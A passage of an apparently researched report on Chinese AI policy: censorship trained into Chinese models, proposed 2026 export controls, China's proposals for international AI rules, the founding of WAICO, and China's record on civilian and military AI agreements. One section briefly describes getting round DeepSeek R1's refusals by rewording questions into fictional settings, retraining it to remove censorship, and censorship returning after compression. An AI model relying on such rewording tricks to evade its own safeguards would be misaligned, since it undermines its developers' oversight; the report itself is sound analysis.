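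All three studies tested models that are now old. DeepSeek and Baidu have since released newer ones, and the November 2025 standard came into force after the tested models appeared. The studies are good evidence that political censorship exists in Chinese models, but weaker evidence of how much a user would encounter today.

### What happens when a model leaves China

Many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. The download contains the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A university in Kenya, for example, can run the model on its own computers without sending anything to China.

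Some controls disappear when a company releases its model for download. In DeepSeek's own app, users have seen an answer to a sensitive question appear and then vanish because a separate filter deleted it. That filter runs on the company's servers, so it isn't part of the download, and neither are the monitors or the suspension of users.

Controls that developers train into a model remain when someone downloads it. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) studied censorship in the downloadable R1 and collected prompts that R1 refused but other models answered. Chinese rules do not require this censorship abroad, because the Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. A company could train an uncensored version for foreigners, but that would cost extra and could embarrass the company at home, so it usually publishes one set of weights for everybody. Foreign users therefore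 get a model that follows China's domestic content rules, even though no Chinese regulator has claimed authority over those users.

Skilled users can get around or remove much of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1. Promptfoo got around many of the model's refusals by rewording questions, for example by putting them in a fictional setting. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained the model. Its staff identified about 300 censored subjects, gathered 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 to answer factually. On more than 1,000 test examples the new version, R1 1776, no longer avoided the subjects, and it performed about as well as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

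But the retraining may have hidden some of the old behaviour rather than erased it. Can Rager, Chris Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). Their attempts to bring back the censorship failed on the full-precision model. When they compressed the model, a common way of making it run on cheaper hardware, it again produced refusals in line with the Party's positions. A user who downloads a "decensored" model and compresses it may therefore get some of the censorship back without noticing. Most users will never retrain a model, so its default answers matter more than what an expert could do with the weights.

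### The export controls proposed in October 2026

The rules so far concern what a model may say inside China, but on 16 October 2026 the government also proposed controls on exporting AI technology. A joint notice from the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Public comment closed on 15 November.

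Under China's export controls, companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited group would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would also include software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. AI-assisted searching for software flaws, which both attackers and defenders use, would be restricted rather than prohibited.

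The restricted group also includes models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or with certain world-leading capabilities. The proposal names no models, but *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as above that size. Parameter count is easy to check but is only a rough measure of danger, since a smaller, newer model can be more capable than a larger, older one. This is presumably why the proposal also includes capabilities.

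The proposal treats open-source releases in two ways. Technology that is already public, through an open release or an academic paper, is exempt from the controls. Future open releases of restricted technology are still controlled but qualify for an automatic licence, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. In a published interview, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that companies would get approval almost as soon as they applied. The practical burden may be slight, but the legal change is larger because companies would have to apply to the government before release. That is the only time when Beijing could stop a model, since no government can recall one once it is on the internet.

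For everything else, the spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Suppose a hospital in Brazil wants to use a restricted Chinese model. If it uses the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, the technology stays on the developer's servers and the controls don't apply. If the developer installs the model on servers in Brazil, it is exporting the model and needs a licence. The licence could be automatic if the developer uses its own cloud there, because it keeps control of the weights. The controls wouldn't apply to a light version that runs on the hospital's own devices.

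From the day of the announcement until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration gave the government information but did not open a new market for DeepSeek.

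Officials justify the proposal mainly on safety grounds. The spokesperson warned that malicious-code technology could reach non-state groups and be used to attack critical infrastructure, and said the aim was to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson called the revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any country. There are also signs of commercial and strategic motives. Analysts quoted in Global Times speak of preventing core technologies from leaving China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Safety explains the restrictions on malware well, but rivalry with the United States better explains the restrictions on chip design, which Chan also reports.

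China has long complained that other countries use national security to restrict technology, and the proposal uses the same justification. The spokesperson responded that every major economy has some export controls. The proposal is so far narrower than a ban on foreign use, and most AI technology could still be exported. According to Xinhua, the ministry also promised easier exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China founded in July, when they need the technology for training, sharing or writing common rules. A government that joined WAICO could therefore gain better access to Chinese AI as well as a voice in the organization.

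## What international rules for AI does China propose?

China proposes international AI rules that would keep outsiders from interfering in a country's AI policy, give developing countries easier access to the technology and set common standards for testing risky models. The access proposals are the most detailed. Three of China's main documents call for risk testing, but none specifies who would run the tests or what would happen if a model failed. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) can help its members coordinate their AI rules but probably can't impose rules on them.

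### The documents from 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and July 2026, China issued four policy documents on international AI rules and sponsored a UN resolution. None of the five is a draft treaty. Some of their clauses protect states from interference, some claim access to technology, and others would create common duties. The duties matter most for judging whether Beijing prefers national control to international agreement, because a government that wanted only to avoid interference would have little reason to propose any.

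Xi Jinping proposed the earliest document, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), in October 2023. It protects states mainly by calling on foreign suppliers to obey local law and by opposing the use of AI to manipulate opinion. Read literally, these clauses might also cover a Chinese model that repeats the Party's positions to users in Kenya. The Initiative also calls for countries to make decisions by consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Consensus also protects sovereignty because a single state can block a rule it dislikes.

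The Initiative states that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It calls for AI technology to be made available under open-source terms and opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It names no country, but American export controls on chips are the obvious example of such measures. If a country can't build large models without foreign chips, a government that refuses to sell it the chips is arguably violating its right to develop AI. Few exporting governments would accept that, and in October 2026 China proposed new AI export controls of its own.

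The duties in the Initiative are vaguer. China wants AI to be tested and regulated according to its level of risk. Developers should keep AI under human control and build it so that others can review, monitor and trace it. Governments should cooperate against terrorist and criminal misuse, and major powers in particular should be prudent about military AI. Developers and national regulators would do most of this work, and the Initiative assigns no international body to check it. It does support UN discussions on "an international institution to govern AI", which is probably the closest that any of the five documents comes to proposing an international authority.

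The 2024 UN resolution is about international cooperation on AI "capacity building", which means helping countries acquire the computers, skills and institutions they need to use AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind recommend action but don't require it. According to *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a June white paper from China's State Council Information Office, China promoted the resolution and has also carried out a capacity-building plan, set up a "Group of Friends" of interested states and held workshops. Such a programme is easy to support because poorer states may gain from it without richer states taking on any obligation.

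The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which came out of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, is more practical in tone. National sovereignty appears in a list of principles and again in the point about the UN, but the plan contains no complaints about monopolies, exclusive groups or the manipulation of opinion. Much of it concerns access, with proposals for data centres and computing power for developing countries, a global platform for sharing data, cross-border open-source communities, joint laboratories and events where AI buyers can meet suppliers. The open flow of technology would cover only "non-sensitive technology resources", a phrase the plan doesn't define, so each government could presumably decide what is too sensitive to share.

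The plan's duties are more specific than those of 2023. Countries would share information about AI safety risks, prepare for emergencies and regularly assess the AI that public bodies use. They would support technical standards in existing organizations such as the International Telecommunication Union, and jointly set standards for the energy and water that AI consumes. The plan also suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which could allow Indonesia, for example, to accept the results of a Chinese laboratory's safety test instead of repeating it.

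For that to work, the two countries would have to agree on what counts as unsafe. They could probably agree to test whether a chatbot helps people write malware, but China's domestic standard also covers political content. The Action Plan doesn't list risks or set pass rates, so it is unclear whether an international test would cover political content too.

The June 2026 white paper from China's State Council Information Office is about global governance as a whole and has only a few passages on AI. It calls sovereign equality "the supreme norm" of relations between states and repeats China's complaint about overstretching national security. It lists AI with cyberspace and outer space as fields where governance has gaps. Its statement that AI governance should "guard the red line of security and ethics" is vague, but it is firmer that weapons should remain under human control "at all times".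 That duty would fall on governments, including China's, whereas many of the duties in the 2023 Initiative fall on developers. The paper suggests no way to check whether a government is complying.

A month later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its position paper on cyber governance, in the year that the UN launched a new forum on digital technology and international security. This paper has the strongest language against interference. It includes the principle of digital sovereignty and states that "No country should be forced to take sides" and that "State governance should not be replaced by private sector governance". It adds that small circles of countries should not take over from international governance, and that no country should unilaterally impose rules on others.

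The paper doesn't define private sector governance. AI companies already decide much about how they test their models and where they offer them, and a company that withholds a model from a country affects that country's options without consulting its government. The demand may target such decisions, industry-written standards, or both. Governments would lead, but companies could still take part. A year earlier, the Action Plan ended by calling for an "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model" and more dialogue between companies from different countries. The two texts are compatible, but the later one puts more emphasis on the state.

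The position paper, however, goes further than the earlier documents on testing. The Initiative and the Action Plan call for a testing system but don't specify whether it would be national or international. The position paper calls for *global* standards and a system for assessing the risk levels of large models. Worry about American models seems to be part of the motive, because the same sentence warns against AI as a tool for the "unilateral pursuit of hegemony". But a global standard would presumably apply to Chinese models too. China would give up some control only if foreign testers could examine those models, and the paper doesn't specify whether they could.

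The position paper also contains the plainest prohibition in any of the five documents, that no country "shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means". Its examples of such infrastructure include energy, transport and finance. The rule covers any cyber attack on these systems, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

### How China founded WAICO

The white paper calls on countries to uphold the UN system "instead of reinventing the wheel", but by then China was already preparing its own organization outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, at the same conference that produced the Action Plan, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. In June 2026, CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster, reported that the government was speeding up the work. It described the organization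 as a response to the Global South (developing countries), which wanted help closing the digital divide.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists others, including Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, and counts ten African countries among the signatories.

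Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference the next day and called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also argued that no single country should monopolise AI and that its development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

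The conference also produced a more concrete offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents this offer as one of the conference's main results. ChinaTechNews cautions that the figure comes from state media and that nobody has independently confirmed it.

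More countries signed within weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July at a meeting with an assistant foreign minister. SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, lists 37 countries, including Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By mid-August the total was 38. No EU or G7 member is on SESEC's list, and neither is India, although India helped China found the BRICS group's development bank.

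Press reports call all these countries members, but the agreement needs three ratifications, not just signatures, to enter into force. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, still described this as a future step in late August. The agreement could enter into force quickly. When China led the creation of an organization for mediating international disputes, 33 countries signed the convention in May 2025. That convention entered into force in August, and the organization opened in October.

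### What the agreement lets WAICO do

The main terms, as Magliveras sets them out article by article, are these:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Bodies | A Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Quorum | Two-thirds of all members |
| Voting | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| Funding | Members' annual contributions, outside donations and income from projects |
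| Joining | Open to every state, with the Council's approval |
| Leaving | At least one year's written notice; existing obligations, such as unpaid contributions, remain |

WAICO is mainly meant to widen access to AI. It is supposed to match members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them, support training and build up open-source software. A health ministry in Zambia, for example, might use it to find a Chinese company that could supply a tool for reading X-rays. WAICO also has a role in rule-making, as it is meant to align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards and bring them closer to what the UN is doing. Its scope is civilian, so it can't take up the white paper's proposal on weapons.

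WAICO's members can be outvoted, which departs from the Initiative's preference for consensus. If all 29 founders ratified the agreement, 20 would make a quorum, and if only 20 attended and all voted, 14 could carry a decision. Magliveras describes no veto or extra votes for China, so in principle China could lose a vote in an organization it founded. If only three countries ratified, two would make a quorum and both would have to agree. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

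Members contribute according to the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. There are ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Companies and individuals can give money too if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. A large Chinese AI company could therefore become a donor, even though China objects to private governance.

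WAICO's guiding principles include sovereignty. SESEC reports that the organization upholds the UN Charter and respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and BRICS Africa Channel gives a similar list that also includes equality and multilateralism. These commitments are general and don't settle, for instance, whether a member could refuse to follow a technical standard the Council adopted by a two-thirds vote.

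WAICO can bind its members on some internal matters. For example, they must pay contributions, which the Council can set over a minority's objections. But an international organization has only the powers its founding treaty gives it, and Magliveras cites no article that lets the Council impose AI rules on members. WAICO's functions are to align, coordinate and promote. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce "legally binding principles and guidelines" without a separate treaty, but doesn't identify the legal basis for them. It is safer to conclude that WAICO can't regulate AI in a member country without that country's consent, and a member that disliked WAICO's direction could leave after a year.

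WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, which is evidence against the claim that Beijing avoids binding international agreements. The evidence is fairly weak because the treaty requires so little. China can join WAICO, host it and help pay for it without changing its chatbot rules or accepting a foreign inspector.

### Support, criticism and the American letter

Guterres endorsed WAICO at the Shanghai conference, calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. He said that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua. His remark about companies resembles the objection to private governance in the position paper that the Foreign Ministry published five days later. But Guterres was arguing for wider participation, and he didn't endorse China's view of sovereignty in the quoted remarks.

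Some of the governments that joined gave practical reasons. According to Addamah's *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry spoke of advancing AI and strengthening its digital partnerships. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. The RCC, a regional communications body of post-Soviet states, hoped for "balanced rules of the game" that would also suit countries still building up their digital capacity (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). These statements don't show that the signatories share Beijing's political reasons for controlling AI, and many may simply want cheaper technology and a say in the rules.

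Another explanation for WAICO's appeal, according to Magliveras, is that the UN has left a gap. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance can't produce binding rules, and Magliveras sees no discussion there of an AI treaty. If WAICO agreed on detailed rules, UN negotiators might find them hard to ignore. This makes Magliveras uneasy because he thinks the UN should have done this work and that WAICO is one state's project.

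Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, also notes that none of the statements on WAICO it examined discussed human rights, although the phrase "safe use of AI" could be stretched to include them. It contrasts this with the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which starts from human rights. The omission supports the broader criticism that an organization founded on respect for sovereignty helps legitimize state control of AI. If a member used AI to censor its critics, WAICO's principles would give the other members little basis for objecting.

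The criticism has limits, because WAICO's stated purposes include ethical and trustworthy AI, and nothing in the terms Magliveras describes requires a member to copy China's controls. Brazil and South Africa can sign and still keep their own laws on speech and privacy. WAICO probably wouldn't stop a member from using AI for repression, but there is little sign so far that it would encourage one to.

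Chinese influence could also spread through technology, without any vote in the Council. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. It points out that most signatories have limited technical capabilities and asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. This seems plausible. According to Hugging Face figures quoted by ChinaTechNews, Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's Llama 227 million. If a country's programmers already build on Qwen, they have a practical reason to prefer standards that suit it. Their government would still have the right to choose other standards, but switching would cost money.

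The American response came to light in August 2026. The State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed the American-led AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 against "duplicative initiatives", and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". ChinaTechNews reads the letter as an attempt to protect Pax Silica, a group that the United States and six other countries launched in December 2025 and that had since grown to 25 signatories. However, the draft named neither China nor WAICO. The State Department had still not sent it in mid-August, so it is better evidence of what some American officials wanted than of a settled policy.

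The sharpest Chinese reply came from Li Yong, a scholar of the China Society for WTO Studies, who told Global Times that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain to split the global market in two". On 22 July, weeks before ChinaTechNews described the draft, the Foreign Ministry had already stated the official position on taking sides. This position suits China, which gains more from countries that belong to both camps than from countries that join only the American one.

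At least one government, Kazakhstan's, has joined both WAICO and the American-led AI Opportunity Partnership. The Kazakh government's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* announces that Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed the partnership's joint statement in Washington. Madiyev also signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

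## Which AI agreements has China joined or declined?

China has endorsed most of the international declarations on civilian AI since 2023, and it supports the UN's new AI bodies. It is more selective about military AI, having endorsed the first summit text but declined the next two. In December 2025 it also abstained on UN resolutions about autonomous weapons and about AI in nuclear command systems. Almost all of these texts are voluntary, so they are better evidence of which subjects and wording Beijing accepts than of whether it would accept a treaty.

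### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main texts by date, with American decisions for comparison. A dash means China gave no reason specific to that text, or none that the press widely reported.

| Date | Text | Forum | Legal force | China | China's stated reason | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action on military AI | Summit, The Hague | Voluntary | Endorsed | Recommended working through the UN | Endorsed |
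| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit, UK | Voluntary | Endorsed | Equal right of all countries to develop AI | Endorsed |
| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | American initiative | Voluntary | Did not endorse | – | Wrote it |
| Mar 2024 | Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | UN General Assembly | Recommendation | Co-sponsored | – | Wrote it |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Summit, South Korea | Voluntary | Did not endorse | – | Endorsed |
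| Sept 2024 | AI convention | Council of Europe | Binding | Not a signatory; took no part in negotiations | – | Signed |
| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI | Summit, Seoul | Voluntary | Did not endorse | – | Endorsed |
| Nov 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons use | US-China meeting, Lima | Voluntary | Agreed | Military AI needs prudence | Agreed |
| Feb 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Summit, Paris | Voluntary | Endorsed | Sharing the benefits of AI | Refused |
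| Aug 2025 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | UN General Assembly | Recommendation | Supported | Sovereign equality; UN as main channel | No recorded vote; later rejected global AI governance |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on military AI | UN General Assembly | Recommendation | Probably in favour | – | Against |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | UN General Assembly | Recommendation | Abstained | – | Against |
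| Dec 2025 | Resolution on AI in nuclear command | UN General Assembly | Recommendation | Abstained | – | Against |
| Feb 2026 | Pathways to Action on military AI | Summit, A Coruña | Voluntary | Did not endorse | – | Did not endorse |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Summit, India | Voluntary | Endorsed | – | Endorsed |

### Declarations on civilian AI

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union joined the declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and that governments should study the risks together. They also accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, so China could sign without changing any of its rules. At the summit, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister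 of science and technology, repeated a claim from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had published two weeks earlier, that countries have an equal right to AI.

At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, for example by helping a terrorist group build a chemical or biological weapon. China attended the ministers' meeting but didn't endorse their statement. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed a separate set of safety commitments for companies at the same summit. It is unlikely to have signed against Beijing's wishes, so the government probably didn't object to everything on the agenda.

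China endorsed the next declaration, in Paris in February 2025, along with about 60 other signatories. It dealt mostly with inclusion, sustainability and narrowing digital divides, themes close to China's own proposals. The United States and Britain refused to sign. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the American priority was to win the AI race and that safety concerns were a hindrance. Britain, by contrast, complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and national security.

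China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the number of endorsing countries and organizations grew from 88 to 91. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The National's *New global AI declaration 86 countries including UAE back framework in India* (2026) quotes a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty" next to one about multistakeholder engagement. China often asks for the wording on sovereignty, but the United States and dozens of others accepted it too.

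The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding treaty in the table. It requires its parties to make sure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. China would probably dislike the treaty's content, but it can't be said to have declined the treaty because it has never had the chance to sign. China took no part in the negotiations, and states that didn't take part can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the existing parties invite them.

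### UN bodies and resolutions on AI

China is most enthusiastic about the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments. The following month Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the decision "a significant step forward in global AI governance". Ma wanted sovereign equality, more say for developing countries, and the UN as the main channel. He also hoped that the Dialogue and WAICO, then still a proposal, would reinforce each other.

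Outside analysts explain this enthusiasm differently. Basu thinks China increasingly believes it can control the UN and wants global rules to reflect its authoritarian practice at home. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, put more weight on fear. They argue that American export controls on chips and alliances built around "democratic values" convinced Beijing that the West was trying to contain it, so it turned to the UN and the Global South to avoid isolation. China could have both motives, but fear of isolation better explains why it joined several Western-hosted summits it had no prospect of controlling.

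China also contributed to UN texts before the rivalry over AI reached its height. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was one of 24 experts who led the drafting of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, when the United States was not a member. In March 2024, China co-sponsored a US resolution in the General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI. Four months later, the Assembly adopted China's own resolution on capacity building by consensus. The two governments could still support each other's texts then, at least when those texts were about development and imposed no obligations.

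### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states that endorsed the resulting Call to Action, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. RSIS (2023), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, also names China as an endorser. A later wire report, Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, implies that China did not endorse the 2023 text, but that appears to be an error.

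REAIM's Call to Action (2023) was easy to sign. It recognised that countries use military AI differently and asked for more discussion among governments, companies, universities and civil groups. China signed but still recommended working through the UN, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. In this case, neither China's preference for the UN nor the language about non-state participation kept it from joining an agreement outside the UN.

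China then declined the Blueprint for Action at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, said officials considered it more "action-oriented" than the first text. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* noted that one addition concerned keeping AI from helping terrorists and others to spread weapons of mass destruction. China probably didn't decline over that addition, because its own policy calls for limiting the proliferation of military AI. It may have objected to some other provision, or to the general move from discussion to action.

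In February 2026, the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), which was meant to start putting the earlier principles into operation. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Countries would also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so each government could decide how much to reveal. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later reached 45, without China or the United States. Pakistan and Georgia are on the list and also signed the WAICO agreement that July, so countries can join China's organization without following its position on military AI.

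RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives no Chinese explanation for either refusal. The closest is a general statement in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. It objects to "discriminatory and exclusive rules" written by "certain country blocs" and calls for the UN to play the central role. This objection could apply to REAIM, whose organizers didn't invite Russia to Seoul, but China endorsed the 2023 text, from which Russia was also absent.

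The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored resolutions on military AI at the UN. The General Assembly adopted the latest one in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, a United Nations press release, does not list China among the countries that opposed it or abstained, so China either voted in favour or missed the vote. Beijing resisted the two sponsors less at the UN than at their own summits. The change of forum may not be the reason, because the resolution was also less demanding than the Blueprint. Its main practical step was a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva.

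### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. Earlier that year, American officials had urged China and Russia to say this, as the United States, Britain and France already had.

The two leaders signed no agreement and set up no means of verification. Verification would be very hard, since a foreign inspector would need access to some of the most secret software either country has. Neither leader gave up much by making the commitment, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch a nuclear war. It is still the clearest case of China accepting a specific limit on military AI at its main rival's request and outside the UN.

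A year later, China was more cautious about a broader text, a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025. The resolution demanded that countries maintain human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including any that use AI. If a nuclear power used AI to sort radar data and flag a possible missile attack, the Lima statement would allow this as long as a person decided whether to fire back. The resolution would arguably also require people to oversee the system that sorts the data.

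The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. China did not, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. Its caution was therefore normal for a nuclear power, and milder than that of the other four permanent members of the Security Council. According to RSIS, nuclear-armed states took these positions because they don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

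### China's position on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

In April 2018 China told the expert group there that it supported a short protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons, then clarified that it wanted to ban their use but not their development. Under that rule, an army could design, test and stockpile the weapons in peacetime. The ban would matter only in wartime, when the army's enemies might doubt that it would comply.

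China also had to explain which weapons it meant. It listed five features in a 2018 paper, and in a 2022 working paper it used them to define an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
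- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

China would prohibit these weapons. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the laws of war, which include requirements to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Each state would regulate its own "acceptable" weapons.

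Critics usually read the definition as requiring a weapon to have all five features before it is unacceptable. On that reading, the definition excludes almost every weapon an army might want. A drone that circles over a battlefield, identifies tanks and destroys them without human approval would lack the third feature if its operator could call it back, and the fourth if it attacked only tanks. Lacking either one would exempt it from the ban. China could therefore support a prohibition while building large numbers of drones that choose their own targets. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, described this position in 2018 as strategic ambiguity.

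Some weapons would also fit neither category. A drone that attacks only tanks but can't be recalled isn't "unacceptable", because it discriminates between targets, and it isn't "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it. China's paper doesn't make clear which rules would apply to it. The proposed ban would add little to existing law, because the laws of war already prohibit weapons that kill regardless of the target.

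China has a partial reply, since the 2022 paper says that unacceptable weapons are "not limited to" the five features, which leaves room for a wider ban. China has also argued that governments should agree on what they are discussing before they prohibit it, and shouldn't hold back useful AI in the meantime. Its approach of banning some weapons and regulating the rest is also fairly common. The International Committee of the Red Cross supports a version of it, but would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people or whose effects its users can't sufficiently predict.

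The rule for acceptable weapons is the more demanding half of China's proposal. A treaty requiring a working off switch on every autonomous weapon would force armies to keep a communications link to each drone, which enemies could jam. But China leaves this rule to national regulation. The 2025 white paper uses broader language, calling for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, but does not specify which systems are relevant.

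China's votes fit this position. It abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). It abstained again in December 2025, when the vote was 164 to 6. In the later resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to these weapons and asked the parties in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The UN's summary doesn't give China's reasons for abstaining. China may have wanted to avoid momentum towards a treaty that defines these weapons more broadly than China does.

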